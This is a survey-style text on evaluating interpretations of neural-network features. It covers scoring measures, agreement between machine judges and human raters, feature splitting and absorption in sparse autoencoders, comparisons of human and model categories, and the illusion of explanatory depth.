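A score also depends on how the researcher compares the predictions with the activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". The table compares four descriptions using three measures.

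| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the proportion of the activating pictures that the description covers. "Animal" covers all three, so it scores as well as "pet". Precision is the proportion of the covered pictures that activate the neuron. Both dog pictures activate it, so "dog" scores as well as "pet". Overlap is the proportion of pictures that do both, out of all those that activate the neuron or fit the description. Only "pet" gets a perfect score. The paper calls this intersection over union, or IoU.

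The first two terms are easy to confuse because they swap meanings if you treat the description as the truth and the neuron as a detector of pets. Tian and colleagues also treated the description as the truth when they measured a feature's sensitivity, the proportion of similar new texts that activate it. "Sensitivity" is normally another name for recall, but their measure corresponds to precision in the table.

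Text features raise the same problem. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall.

### Deleting and adding labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns the example into two tests of the measures. Both start with a list of the inputs that fit the correct description. The missing-labels test deletes half the list at random, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs that don't fit, which makes the description too broad. For the pet neuron, doubling the list would add the bear, monkey and flamingo, turning "pet" into "animal".

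A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. The table shows how often the scores of six measures fell noticeably, averaged over real neurons from several vision and language models.

| Measure | Score fell after deleting labels | Score fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |
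| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

To pass, a measure's score had to fall in more than 90% of cases in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ones that matched a description perfectly. Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, overlap, cosine similarity (which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages), the F1-score (which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low), and the area under the precision-recall curve (which summarises precision and recall at every cut-off).

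The last row of the table matters most for machine judges, because Bills and colleagues computed their correlations on such a mixture of strongest-activating and random inputs. The mixture contains far more activating inputs than ordinary text, so the score is closer to recall, and a description can be too broad without its score dropping much. This helps explain why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the GPT-4 descriptions with the highest scores.

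A further experiment used neurons whose function the researchers already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. The researchers scored each measure on how consistently it ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, but it scored only 0.66 when they computed it on the mixture. The other four measures that had passed ranked next.

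A measure that passes both tests still isn't sufficient, because its result depends on the inputs used. Dugan and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the description "the word 'Tom'" will get a perfect score on any measure. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of their descriptions into exact search patterns. About half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

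### False alarms for rare features

Most of the measures that failed did so because features are rarely active. Suppose a judge correctly predicts 90% of a feature's activations (hits) and wrongly predicts activation on 10% of the inputs where the feature is inactive (false alarms). If half of the test inputs activate the feature, the judge is right on 90% of all inputs, and 90% of the activations it predicts are real.

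Now suppose the feature is active on 1% of 10,000 inputs. The judge finds 90 of the 100 activating inputs but also wrongly picks 990 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of its 1,080 predicted activations, or about 8%, are real.

| | Half of inputs activate the feature | 1% of inputs activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted activations that are real | 90% | 8% |
| Overlap | 0.82 | 0.08 |
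| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, a person who searched a document collection with this description would get 11 wrong results out of every 12. A judge that always answered "inactive" would be even more accurate in that case, at 99%. On SAEBench's 14 passages, the same judge would be right 71% of the time if none of the random passages activate the feature.

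For such a rare feature, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.1% for 90% of the predicted activations to be real. Ten random passages are far too few to measure this, since even a judge with a 10% false-alarm rate has a 35% chance of raising no false alarms on them. Many SAE features are active on far fewer than 1% of tokens, so a test needs many ordinary inputs as well as a few well-chosen near misses.

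### Good scores without a description

A test can also contain clues that make the description unnecessary. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their descriptions. The software had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around its strongest activation, so the middle token was nearly always marked in these passages and rarely in the others.

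A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description or the text, had an accuracy of 97.9%, the average of its rates on activating and other passages. The language models that had judged these features averaged 83.8%. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. A second rule, which only counts the marks and depends less on the reconstruction, reached 96.9%.

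Chen did not find that the models used the clue in the middle token, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Whether they used the number of marks remains an open question. One judge, a commercial model called Jev, also ranked features in a similar order on passages with and without the position clue. However, a rule that ignores the description can score higher than 83.8%, so that score means little.

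A simple control is to give the judge descriptions of other features. On passages cut at random points, Jev's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 on average when it had the right descriptions, and at 0.01 when Chen shuffled them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, scored 0.19 with the right descriptions and 0.02 with shuffled ones. For both models, the difference must come from the descriptions. Colin and colleagues used the same kind of control with people, replacing the informative example images with uninformative ones.

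### Accurate, usable by a model, usable by a person

Researchers often take a high machine score to mean that a description is good. "Good" can mean that the description is accurate, that a model can use it to predict activations, or that a person can. An exact search pattern, for example, may be accurate and easy for a program to use but unreadable to most people. A model and a person can also disagree about what a description such as "sports" covers, just as two people can. The table shows which of these claims each kind of experiment supports.

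| Experiment | What good results support |
|---|---|
| Compare the inputs that fit a description with the feature's activations on a representative sample | The description is accurate |
| A model predicts activations from right and shuffled descriptions | A model can use the description |
| People predict activations from a description they did not write | A person can use the description |
| People study examples, write their own descriptions and predict activations | People can understand the feature, but not necessarily someone else's description of it |
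| People and a model rate how good descriptions seem | The model's ratings resemble people's ratings |

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Terra a version of the forced-choice task, in which it had to pick the more activating of two similar images. For pictures of birds and cars, it was right 59% to 63% of the time with only a text description of the feature, and 68% to 73% of the time when it saw strongly and weakly activating images instead. The same model had written the descriptions, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the difference, and the text must have left out something that the images showed.

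Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) found the opposite for medical text in *Explanations that Transfer*. They used MedGemma, a small medical language model, as the judge. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.44 when it was given descriptions and at 0.31 when it was given example passages. A weaker model may need to be told what the examples have in common. Neither result shows whether people would do better with a description or with examples.

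### People and models that give similar ratings

Some researchers check a machine judge by asking people to rate the same descriptions. Liu and colleagues had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how well a description connects what activates a feature with what the feature does to the output. For example, a feature might respond to cats and make words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rated 40 features without seeing the model's ratings. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.81 and 0.78, and they agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions in 95% and 92.5% of cases.

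In *ScopeSAE* (2026), people and GPT-4o gave identical interpretability ratings to 91 of 100 features. This is good evidence that a model can replace people at rating features. But neither the people nor GPT-4o had to predict anything, so they may have agreed on descriptions that only sounded plausible. People readily find a reason why a set of examples belongs together, and a model trained on human writing may find the same reason.

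Asking people to compare descriptions with real inputs is stricter only if the inputs vary. According to *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, earlier studies used only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, so they measured only recall.

### People who do the judge's task

Another way to check a machine judge is to have people make the same predictions. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated GPT-5-mini's task for 30 features. Their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but this figure includes passages where both judged the feature inactive. Two judges who each answered "inactive" at random 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of passages. The scores computed from the annotators' answers had a correlation of 0.74 with those computed from the model's, which is a better guide to whether they found the same features easy. On 150 passages in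 *RouterInterp* (2026), a model agreed with people about as often as two people agreed with each other, though a sample that small could miss a modest difference.

The survey in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared people with a machine judge of image features. Some language models can't process images, so the researchers divided each picture into 16 patches and used another model to caption each patch. A Gemma model used the captions and activations for five pictures to describe what the feature responds to. It then predicted the activation of every patch in ten other pictures from their captions. The score was the correlation between its predictions and the real activations.

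The people in the survey saw the pictures themselves and rated each patch as low, medium or high. The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants because their descriptions were missing or too vague. They also left six of the 20 pictures out of the main comparison because every patch had the lowest rating, so no correlation could be calculated. For the remaining 14 pictures, the model's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.62. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

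The comparison was also between pictures, not between features, of which there were only two. The model scored higher than people on both.

| Feature | Model's score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Water was easier for both the model and the people, which alone could produce some of the correlation between pictures. A survey with many features would show whether the judge can identify the ones people understand. The model's lead also shows that a feature can get a high machine score even when people predict it much less well. But the people used their own descriptions, so this survey doesn't show how well they would have done with the model's.

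Most participants mentioned branches and water, but they varied widely in how well they predicted the activations. Seven of the 16 correctly rated all or nearly all of the six inactive pictures, and these seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. A basic-level word such as "water" may be enough to name a feature but not to predict where it is inactive.

### Measures that disagree with one another

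The same researchers compared seven measures of SAE quality across 27 combinations of SAE type, image model and picture collection. Some of the measures, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs the activations, relate only indirectly to interpretability. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those three correlations were in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

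Even the two measures designed to reflect interpretability gave conflicting results. These were the machine judge's score and the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are to one another. The combination with the highest average judge score, 0.43, had one of the lowest monosemanticity scores, 0.001. The combination with the highest monosemanticity score, 0.106, had a judge score of only 0.16.

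Part of this disagreement may come from how rarely the features are active. The paper's monosemanticity formula sums the similarities between activating images but divides by the number of all image pairs, including those with inactive images. If a feature is fully active on 10% of the images and these are identical, its score is still only about 0.01. A feature can therefore score low because it is rarely active, even if its images are perfectly consistent. Errors in the captions can also lower the judge's score, no matter how clear the feature is to someone looking at the images.

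Because these measures disagree, researchers can't choose whichever is easiest to run and assume that it reflects human understanding. To find out which of them do, if any, researchers would need to collect human predictions for features that score high on one measure and low on another.

### People who use a model's description

A few studies have tested directly whether people can use descriptions written by a model. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each judged 50 features. They read a description and two texts on similar subjects, then chose the text they thought activated the feature. A description that gave only the general subject would have been little help, because both texts were likely to fit it. The annotators did not know which method had produced the description, and they chose correctly more often with descriptions from the paper's own method than with those from other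 methods.

Bouchacourt and Brison ran a similar test with five medical experts. The features came from an SAE trained on the internal representations of a medical search system, and MedGemma wrote the descriptions. The researchers randomly chose 30 features from the 60 with the highest machine scores. The experts read descriptions and passages and rated how likely each passage was to activate the feature described, using a four-point scale. Fifteen of the passages did activate the feature.

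The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. This is good evidence that medical experts can use these descriptions. It doesn't show how well a patient would do with them, or how well a single expert would do, because averaging five ratings removes some individual mistakes.

The choice of features limits the result more seriously. All of them had high machine scores, so the study can't show whether people do worse on features with low scores. A machine judge would have to predict this difference to stand in for people. The experts' correlation of 0.81 also isn't comparable with MedGemma's 0.44, because MedGemma's covers a much broader selection of features.

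Half of the passages activated the feature, much more than in ordinary use. In the SAE that the paper examines most closely, a passage activates at most 64 of 3,072 features, or about 2%. The experts missed three activations and had no false alarms. But with only 15 inactive passages, they would have had a 46% chance of making no false alarms even if their true false-alarm rate were 5%. At that rate, only about a quarter of the activations they predicted in ordinary passages would be real.

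## Measurements comparing the categories of models with those of people

A machine judge scores one feature at a time. Some researchers instead give a whole model the tasks and word lists that psychologists devised for people, and measure how closely its results match people's. A close match doesn't show that the model's features match human categories.

### Basic-level names for pictures

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether two models that accept images, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, name things at the basic level. They took 50 pictures from each of 565 everyday categories, such as "anchor" and "antelope", and asked each model to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. An answer counted as basic if it contained the category's name. They repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to answer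 as an expert. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Pictures and prompt | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures, plain prompt | 60.3% | 52.3% |
| Biological categories, plain prompt | 63.0% | 54.0% |
| Other categories, plain prompt | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| All pictures, expert prompt | 54.4% | 49.2% |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the human preference for basic names and experts' tendency to be more specific. The preference is much weaker than in the students Rosch and colleagues tested, who gave basic names almost every time, though part of the gap may come from the scoring. The scoring matches words, so it can miss a synonym, such as "plane" for "airplane", and it counts "passenger airplane" as basic although it is more specific. The dataset's makers also chose the categories by how often people use the words, so a model that simply favours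 common words would seem to prefer the basic level.

The expert result is harder to interpret. The prompt made the model name a profession before describing the picture, and the researchers capped answers at 30 tokens, so some answers may have been cut off before the model named the object. The prompt also added no knowledge, whereas Tanaka and Taylor's birdwatchers had at least ten years' experience.

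### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) studied categories below the basic level. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list members of 187 categories, such as kinds of dog, fir or glass. They scored each answer's availability, which is higher if many people give the answer and give it early. Six language models and two vision-language models did the same task.

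Many of the models' answers did not name real kinds. Between 18% and 47% of each model's answers never appeared in a large collection of Italian text. Even the model with the fewest such answers extended real names into invented ones, such as "red California fir". Among the answers that did appear, each model's five most available overlapped with people's five most available by only 10% to 24% on average.

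Low overlap between a model's examples and people's doesn't necessarily mean that their categories differ. For dogs, the model with the best overall score shared Labrador, German shepherd and golden retriever with the Italians, but listed beagle and husky instead of dachshund and chihuahua. Two groups of Italians wouldn't produce identical lists either, so the overlap between two halves of the human sample would be a fairer standard than 100%.

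The models did better when they only had to choose a category. Given up to ten of people's examples, they picked the right basic category out of 187 in 84% to 98% of cases, but the right broad category out of 12 in only 38% to 64%. This difference may not reflect a basic-level advantage, because many of the examples contain the basic category's name, as "abete di Natale" (Christmas fir) contains "abete" (fir).

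In the last task, the models had to rank people's most available example above their least available one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model was right 59% of the time when the two examples had similar availability and 70% when their availability differed greatly.

### Typicality in activations and in answers

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with the results of classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers sorted the items' embeddings with k-means, a standard method, into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

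At each model's best layer, the score averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60. Older methods that give each word a single fixed embedding, based on the words that tend to appear near it, did about as well as modern models, so separating categories such as furniture and birds evidently doesn't require a sophisticated model.

The models matched people's ratings of typicality only weakly. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding is to that of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared this closeness with the ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The layers that best separated the categories matched the ratings less well.

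Other studies report much closer agreement. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64, and a 2021 study in which older models' responses to sentences such as "football is a sport" gave correlations of 0.24 to 0.41. These results are compatible with Shani and colleagues', because a model can use all its layers to answer a question, while the distance between two embeddings is a single number computed from one layer. A low correlation shows that this distance doesn't track typicality, but the information may still be elsewhere in the model.

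### Compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently people and models divide up the same items. A good set of categories should be simple, but should also keep similar things together. They combined the two aims in a score, where lower is better:

score = complexity + average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster

complexity = log₂N − (1/N) × the sum, over all clusters, of n log₂n

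Here N is the number of items and n is the number in a given cluster. The complexity is the average number of bits needed to specify an item's cluster. It is zero if all the items are in one cluster.

The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models compress aggressively, while people accept some inefficiency in return for richer and more flexible categories.

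However, the comparison favours the models, because k-means chooses clusters to minimise the second term of the score and the researchers measured distances in the model's own embedding space. Suppose, for example, that a model places five animals along a line, with trout at 0, salmon at 1, whale at 2, cow at 8 and dog at 9.

| Grouping | Complexity | Average squared distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
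| Trout and salmon; whale, cow and dog | 0.97 | 5.83 | 6.80 |
| Trout, salmon and whale; cow and dog | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

The grouping that puts whales with fish scores much higher because this model places whales near fish. But the grouping that puts whales with mammals is more useful for predicting whether an animal breathes air or produces milk, and Corter and Gluck's measure rewarded usefulness for prediction. A fairer test would also score both groupings using distances based on people's similarity judgments. The result shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's embedding space, which is a weaker claim than that people and models pursue different goals.

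### Why similarity overall says little about single features

None of these measurements can show that a particular feature is understandable. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first detecting animals and the second detecting vehicles, so that animals produce the activations (1, 0) and vehicles produce (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes these activations to (0.71, 0.71) for animals and (−0.71, 0.71) for vehicles. The distances and angles between items stay the same, so Shani and colleagues' clusters and typicality scores would too. If the next layer's weights compensate for the rotation, the model also gives the same answers. But the second neuron now responds equally to animals and vehicles.

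A model could therefore match people perfectly on every test so far and still have unreadable neurons. The correlation that Colin and colleagues found between coarse similarity and people's scores can't settle the matter either, because it compares averages for six whole models. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover readable directions however the model's representation is rotated. Whether their features match human categories depends on how the autoencoder divides up what the model represents, and researchers have documented two ways this division can go wrong.

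### How a broad feature splits

Suppose a model represents a comma as the sum of two directions, one for punctuation in general and one for commas. A small SAE might have room for only one punctuation feature, which activates on commas, full stops and question marks alike and loses the differences between them. A larger SAE can have a separate feature for each mark, whose direction includes both "punctuation" and the specific mark. A single active feature then reconstructs a comma completely, so a general punctuation feature would only add to the sparsity penalty. In this process, called feature splitting, several narrow features replace the general one.

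Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a split feature in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One of these SAEs has two features for tokens that begin with L, one for lowercase and one for the capital. To detect such splits, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise these tokens from one feature, then from two, and checked whether the second feature made it markedly more accurate.

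They don't consider a split like this a problem in itself, because both features are easy to identify. A person who saw only the lowercase feature's examples might well label it "begins with L" and overlook the case, much as a layperson might label a sparrow feature "birds". But testing the feature on a few words that begin with a capital L would expose that mistake.

### How a general feature acquires exceptions

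Feature absorption is more troublesome, because the general feature remains but fails to activate in some cases where it should. Chanin and colleagues' main example is the word "short". Suppose the model represents it as s + w, where s and w are perpendicular unit vectors, s for "begins with S" and w for the word itself.

The readable solution has one feature for each direction, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points in the combined direction (s + w)/√2, it can reconstruct the word by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is about 30% lower.

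The S feature now has to stay off for "short", since otherwise the SAE would add s twice. Even a plain weighted sum can easily do this. If the feature subtracts the amount of w from the amount of s, it gives 1 for other S-words and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The general feature now detects words that begin with S, except "short".

Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect in artificial data with four known features. When these occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of the data, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The SAE's version of the more common feature stayed off whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's cases.

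In Gemma Scope, researchers found a feature that responds to most tokens beginning with S but not to "short", which activates a different feature instead. The second feature's direction matches "begins with S" only about a fifth as well as the first's, but the second feature is about five times as active on "short", so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off disrupted the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Switching it off had little effect once the researchers had removed the "begins with S" part of its direction, which shows that the "short" feature had been supplying the first-letter information.

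Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and there was more of it in larger or sparser SAEs. The measure counts only cases in which the general feature is completely off and one other feature clearly dominates, so it probably undercounts absorption.

### Exceptions that examples don't show

The S feature looks clear to someone reading its strongest examples, because "begins with S" describes every one. But "short" doesn't activate the feature at all, so it can't appear among these examples or among the weaker activations.

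Testing ordinary near misses, such as words that begin with C or Z, doesn't expose the problem either. These words don't activate the feature, so a careful interpreter might become more confident in the description. Only S-words that fail to activate the feature show that the description is too broad, and Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test looks for such cases.

A feature may also fail to respond to members of its category that a person would be unlikely to check. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a model trained on simple children's stories. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the feature for female words no longer responded to it. A dedicated feature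 is more useful to an SAE if the case is common, so the missing members may often be familiar ones. People are usually uncertain about borderline cases, such as whether a rug or a bookend is furniture, whereas a bird feature might leave out robins if they had a feature of their own.

People can learn a rule with exceptions. The students in Nosofsky and colleagues' study did, but they had only eight figures to learn and were corrected after every mistake. Someone trying to interpret the S feature gets no corrections, and nothing about the meaning of "short" suggests that it should be an exception.

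Reading several features together can help, depending on how the reader combines them. Zhang and colleagues analyse groups of features that must all be active at once, and show that adding a feature to such a group can only shrink the set of inputs it covers. This helps narrow down a polysemantic feature. But when a feature for S-words misses "short" and a separate feature covers it, the reader has to accept either feature, and must first discover that the second one exists.

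### Training an SAE at several levels

Bussmann and colleagues designed a remedy named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations several times, using only its first few features, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. Their main version had 65,536 features and nested sets of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Training minimizes the sum of the errors:

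loss = error with the first 2,048 features + error with the first 6,144 + … + error with all 65,536

The full version includes a further small term. If the S feature is in the first set and the "short" feature is only in a later one, the first set has to represent "short" without the "short" feature. Turning off the S feature would then increase the first error, so training favors keeping it on.

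The table compares this SAE with a standard one. Both were for Gemma 2 2B and averaged 40 active features per token.

| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large reduction in absorption with a small loss of accuracy, although training took about 50% longer. Yet a machine judge rated the two SAEs' features about equally interpretable, possibly because such tests mix a feature's active examples with other text, which would seldom include the absorbed cases. If so, the ratings wouldn't reflect the reduction in absorption. Bussmann and colleagues leave to future work whether people understand the new features better.

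Another problem is that training an SAE again may not produce the same useful features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each narrow feature has a broader parent feature and can be active only when the parent is. These SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, but had more features that never became active.

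Cao and colleagues also show that one feature isn't necessarily a kind of another just because the two are active together. One parent feature responded mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children responded to more specific uses of such words, but a third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was weakly active on those political words for no clear reason, so the pair passed the usual test. The researchers therefore also require that the parent's direction help represent whatever the child responds to.

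### Requirements for a sensible hierarchy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of features. Each feature should be interpretable, a child should be more specific than its parent, and children of the same parent should resemble one another. The other four requirements concern activations. When a child is active, its parent should be active too, usually at least as strongly. An active parent should often have an active child, and the activations of parent and child should increase together.

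Their running example is a "tennis" feature with children such as "tennis racket". Three of the measures are

implication = share of inputs with an active child on which the parent is also active

refinement = share of inputs with an active parent on which at least one child is also active

correlation = rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child, whenever any child is active

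Suppose "tennis racket" is active on 20 pictures and "tennis" is active on 18 of them. The implication score is 18/20, or 0.9. If "tennis" is active on 100 pictures in all and has no other children, its refinement score is 18/100, or 0.18, and the hierarchy adds no detail on the other 82 pictures.

The researchers tested a standard SAE, two kinds of Matryoshka SAE and three other designs on the activations of three vision models. One Matryoshka SAE used nested sets of features, like Bussmann and colleagues'. The other used the same features throughout but varied how many could be active. For most designs, the researchers had to construct the hierarchy afterwards by linking features whose implication score was about 0.9 or higher. This excluded pairs with severe absorption, so the high implication scores are partly a product of the method.

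For the vision model CLIP, about a third of the standard SAE's 6,144 features belonged to a hierarchy, and most designs had few features beyond the second level. The Matryoshka SAE with varying numbers of active features did best, with over half of its features in the hierarchy and more than a thousand of them at the third level or deeper. A design with a fixed hierarchy had consistent activations by construction, but its child features were often incoherent and less specific than their parents.

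Absorption damaged the hierarchies even when parent and child features were both active. In every design, many parents' activation fell as their children's rose, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The Matryoshka SAEs reduced all-or-nothing absorption but not soft absorption. Soft absorption is another reason not to treat activation as graded membership, since a picture that clearly shows a tennis racket might activate "tennis" only weakly.

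Grandien and colleagues' measures rely on similarities between image embeddings, not on human judgment. The measure of whether children are more specific than their parents works on a known hierarchy, scoring ImageNet's categories 0.94 out of 1. But few people would make some of the learned groupings. One feature, "pool", has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from captions as well as pictures. A person can understand this grouping as a pun, but would hardly call it a kind of thing.

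### Features without a human counterpart

An English speaker can explain "pool", but Cao and colleagues describe a feature that is active on about 20% of tokens and has no meaning they could identify from those tokens. Other features may follow a real pattern that people have no word for.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for such patterns. They think a useful new word is general enough to apply often but specific enough to be informative. Categories with high category utility strike much the same balance. An unfamiliar label would also remind researchers to check whether a neuron matches a human concept. If they call it a "sentiment" neuron, they are likely to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment.

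Hewitt and colleagues' best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In a 2023 study, researchers extracted new strategic ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary language might often serve in place of a new word, but reply that it would be awkward to use, like describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Psychological research cited by Pedrotti and colleagues, in which labels help people organise what they know, offers some support for this view.

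The chess result may not extend far, because all four grandmasters had won world titles and the researchers had looked for ideas that people could learn. Hewitt and colleagues say that a new concept must be within the learner's reach, but their demonstration mostly involved teaching a model rather than people. They added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained it to respond to them, for example with answers of a certain length or with more varied answers. The model's correct responses don't show that a person can learn a new word from a model.

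People also can't learn where a category ends from a word alone. Two people could call a feature "blick" and still disagree about whether it applies to the next input, unless they had seen contrasting examples and practised with corrections. Such training might be worthwhile for a few important features, but not for millions.

It would also matter whether the feature reflects the model or only the SAE. Someone could learn a word for "begins with S, but isn't 'short'", but a differently trained SAE might have no such feature, and the model itself correctly classifies "short" as beginning with S.

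## Felt and tested understanding in studies of people using explanations

People often think they understand something better than they do. The best-known evidence is the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one can explain how things work, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) summarises the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

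Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. In two of the original studies, the average drop was about half a standard deviation. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that the effect was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and much smaller for facts and film plots. This counts against general overconfidence as the explanation, because it would have affected these kinds of knowledge as much.

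Specialists can also overestimate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. People who interpret network features are often specialists.

### What a rating of understanding measures

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people's first and second ratings were about different things. When asked how well they understand a zipper, people may think of what it does, and realise only when writing the explanation that the question was about how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks how it works and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

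To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz told some of their 83 students from the start to rate their knowledge of the physical mechanism. The drop in ratings was smaller for zippers and disappeared for manual air pumps. Much of the illusion may therefore come from an ambiguous question.

The question "How well do you understand this feature?" is ambiguous in the same way. A person might give a high rating because they know the feature is about water, without claiming to know which pictures of water activate it. A better question would be "How many of the next 20 pictures do you expect to judge correctly?", because researchers can compare the answer with the number the person gets right.

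Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also asked some students to compare each device with similar things before explaining it, expecting the comparison to bring out knowledge the students would otherwise leave out. These students' explanations were just as shallow as the others', and their ratings dropped more. Asking an interpreter how one feature differs from another may likewise fail to produce a deeper description.

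The usual explanation for the drop is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of the thing they are explaining. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* by asking people to re-rate their understanding of things they had not explained. In their second experiment, 156 people explained one of six devices, and 172 others copied out a description of a room. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

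| Task between the two ratings | Devices rated | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one device | The device explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Explain one device | The other five | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Copy a description of a room | All six | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |

After trying to explain how a speedometer works, people rated their knowledge of zippers lower than before, although the attempt could hardly have revealed much about zippers. Ratings fell about half as much when people copied text instead, so part of the drop comes from rating the same thing twice. A lower second rating is therefore weak evidence that someone has found a particular gap. Neither rating measures how much the person knows, which requires a test with right and wrong answers.

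### Why a fluent description is not enough

Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that laypeople's theories of how the world works are coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. People trying to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct components. A child may insist that all birds fly, that a penguin is a bird and that penguins cannot fly. Students who think they have understood a passage often miss outright contradictions in it.

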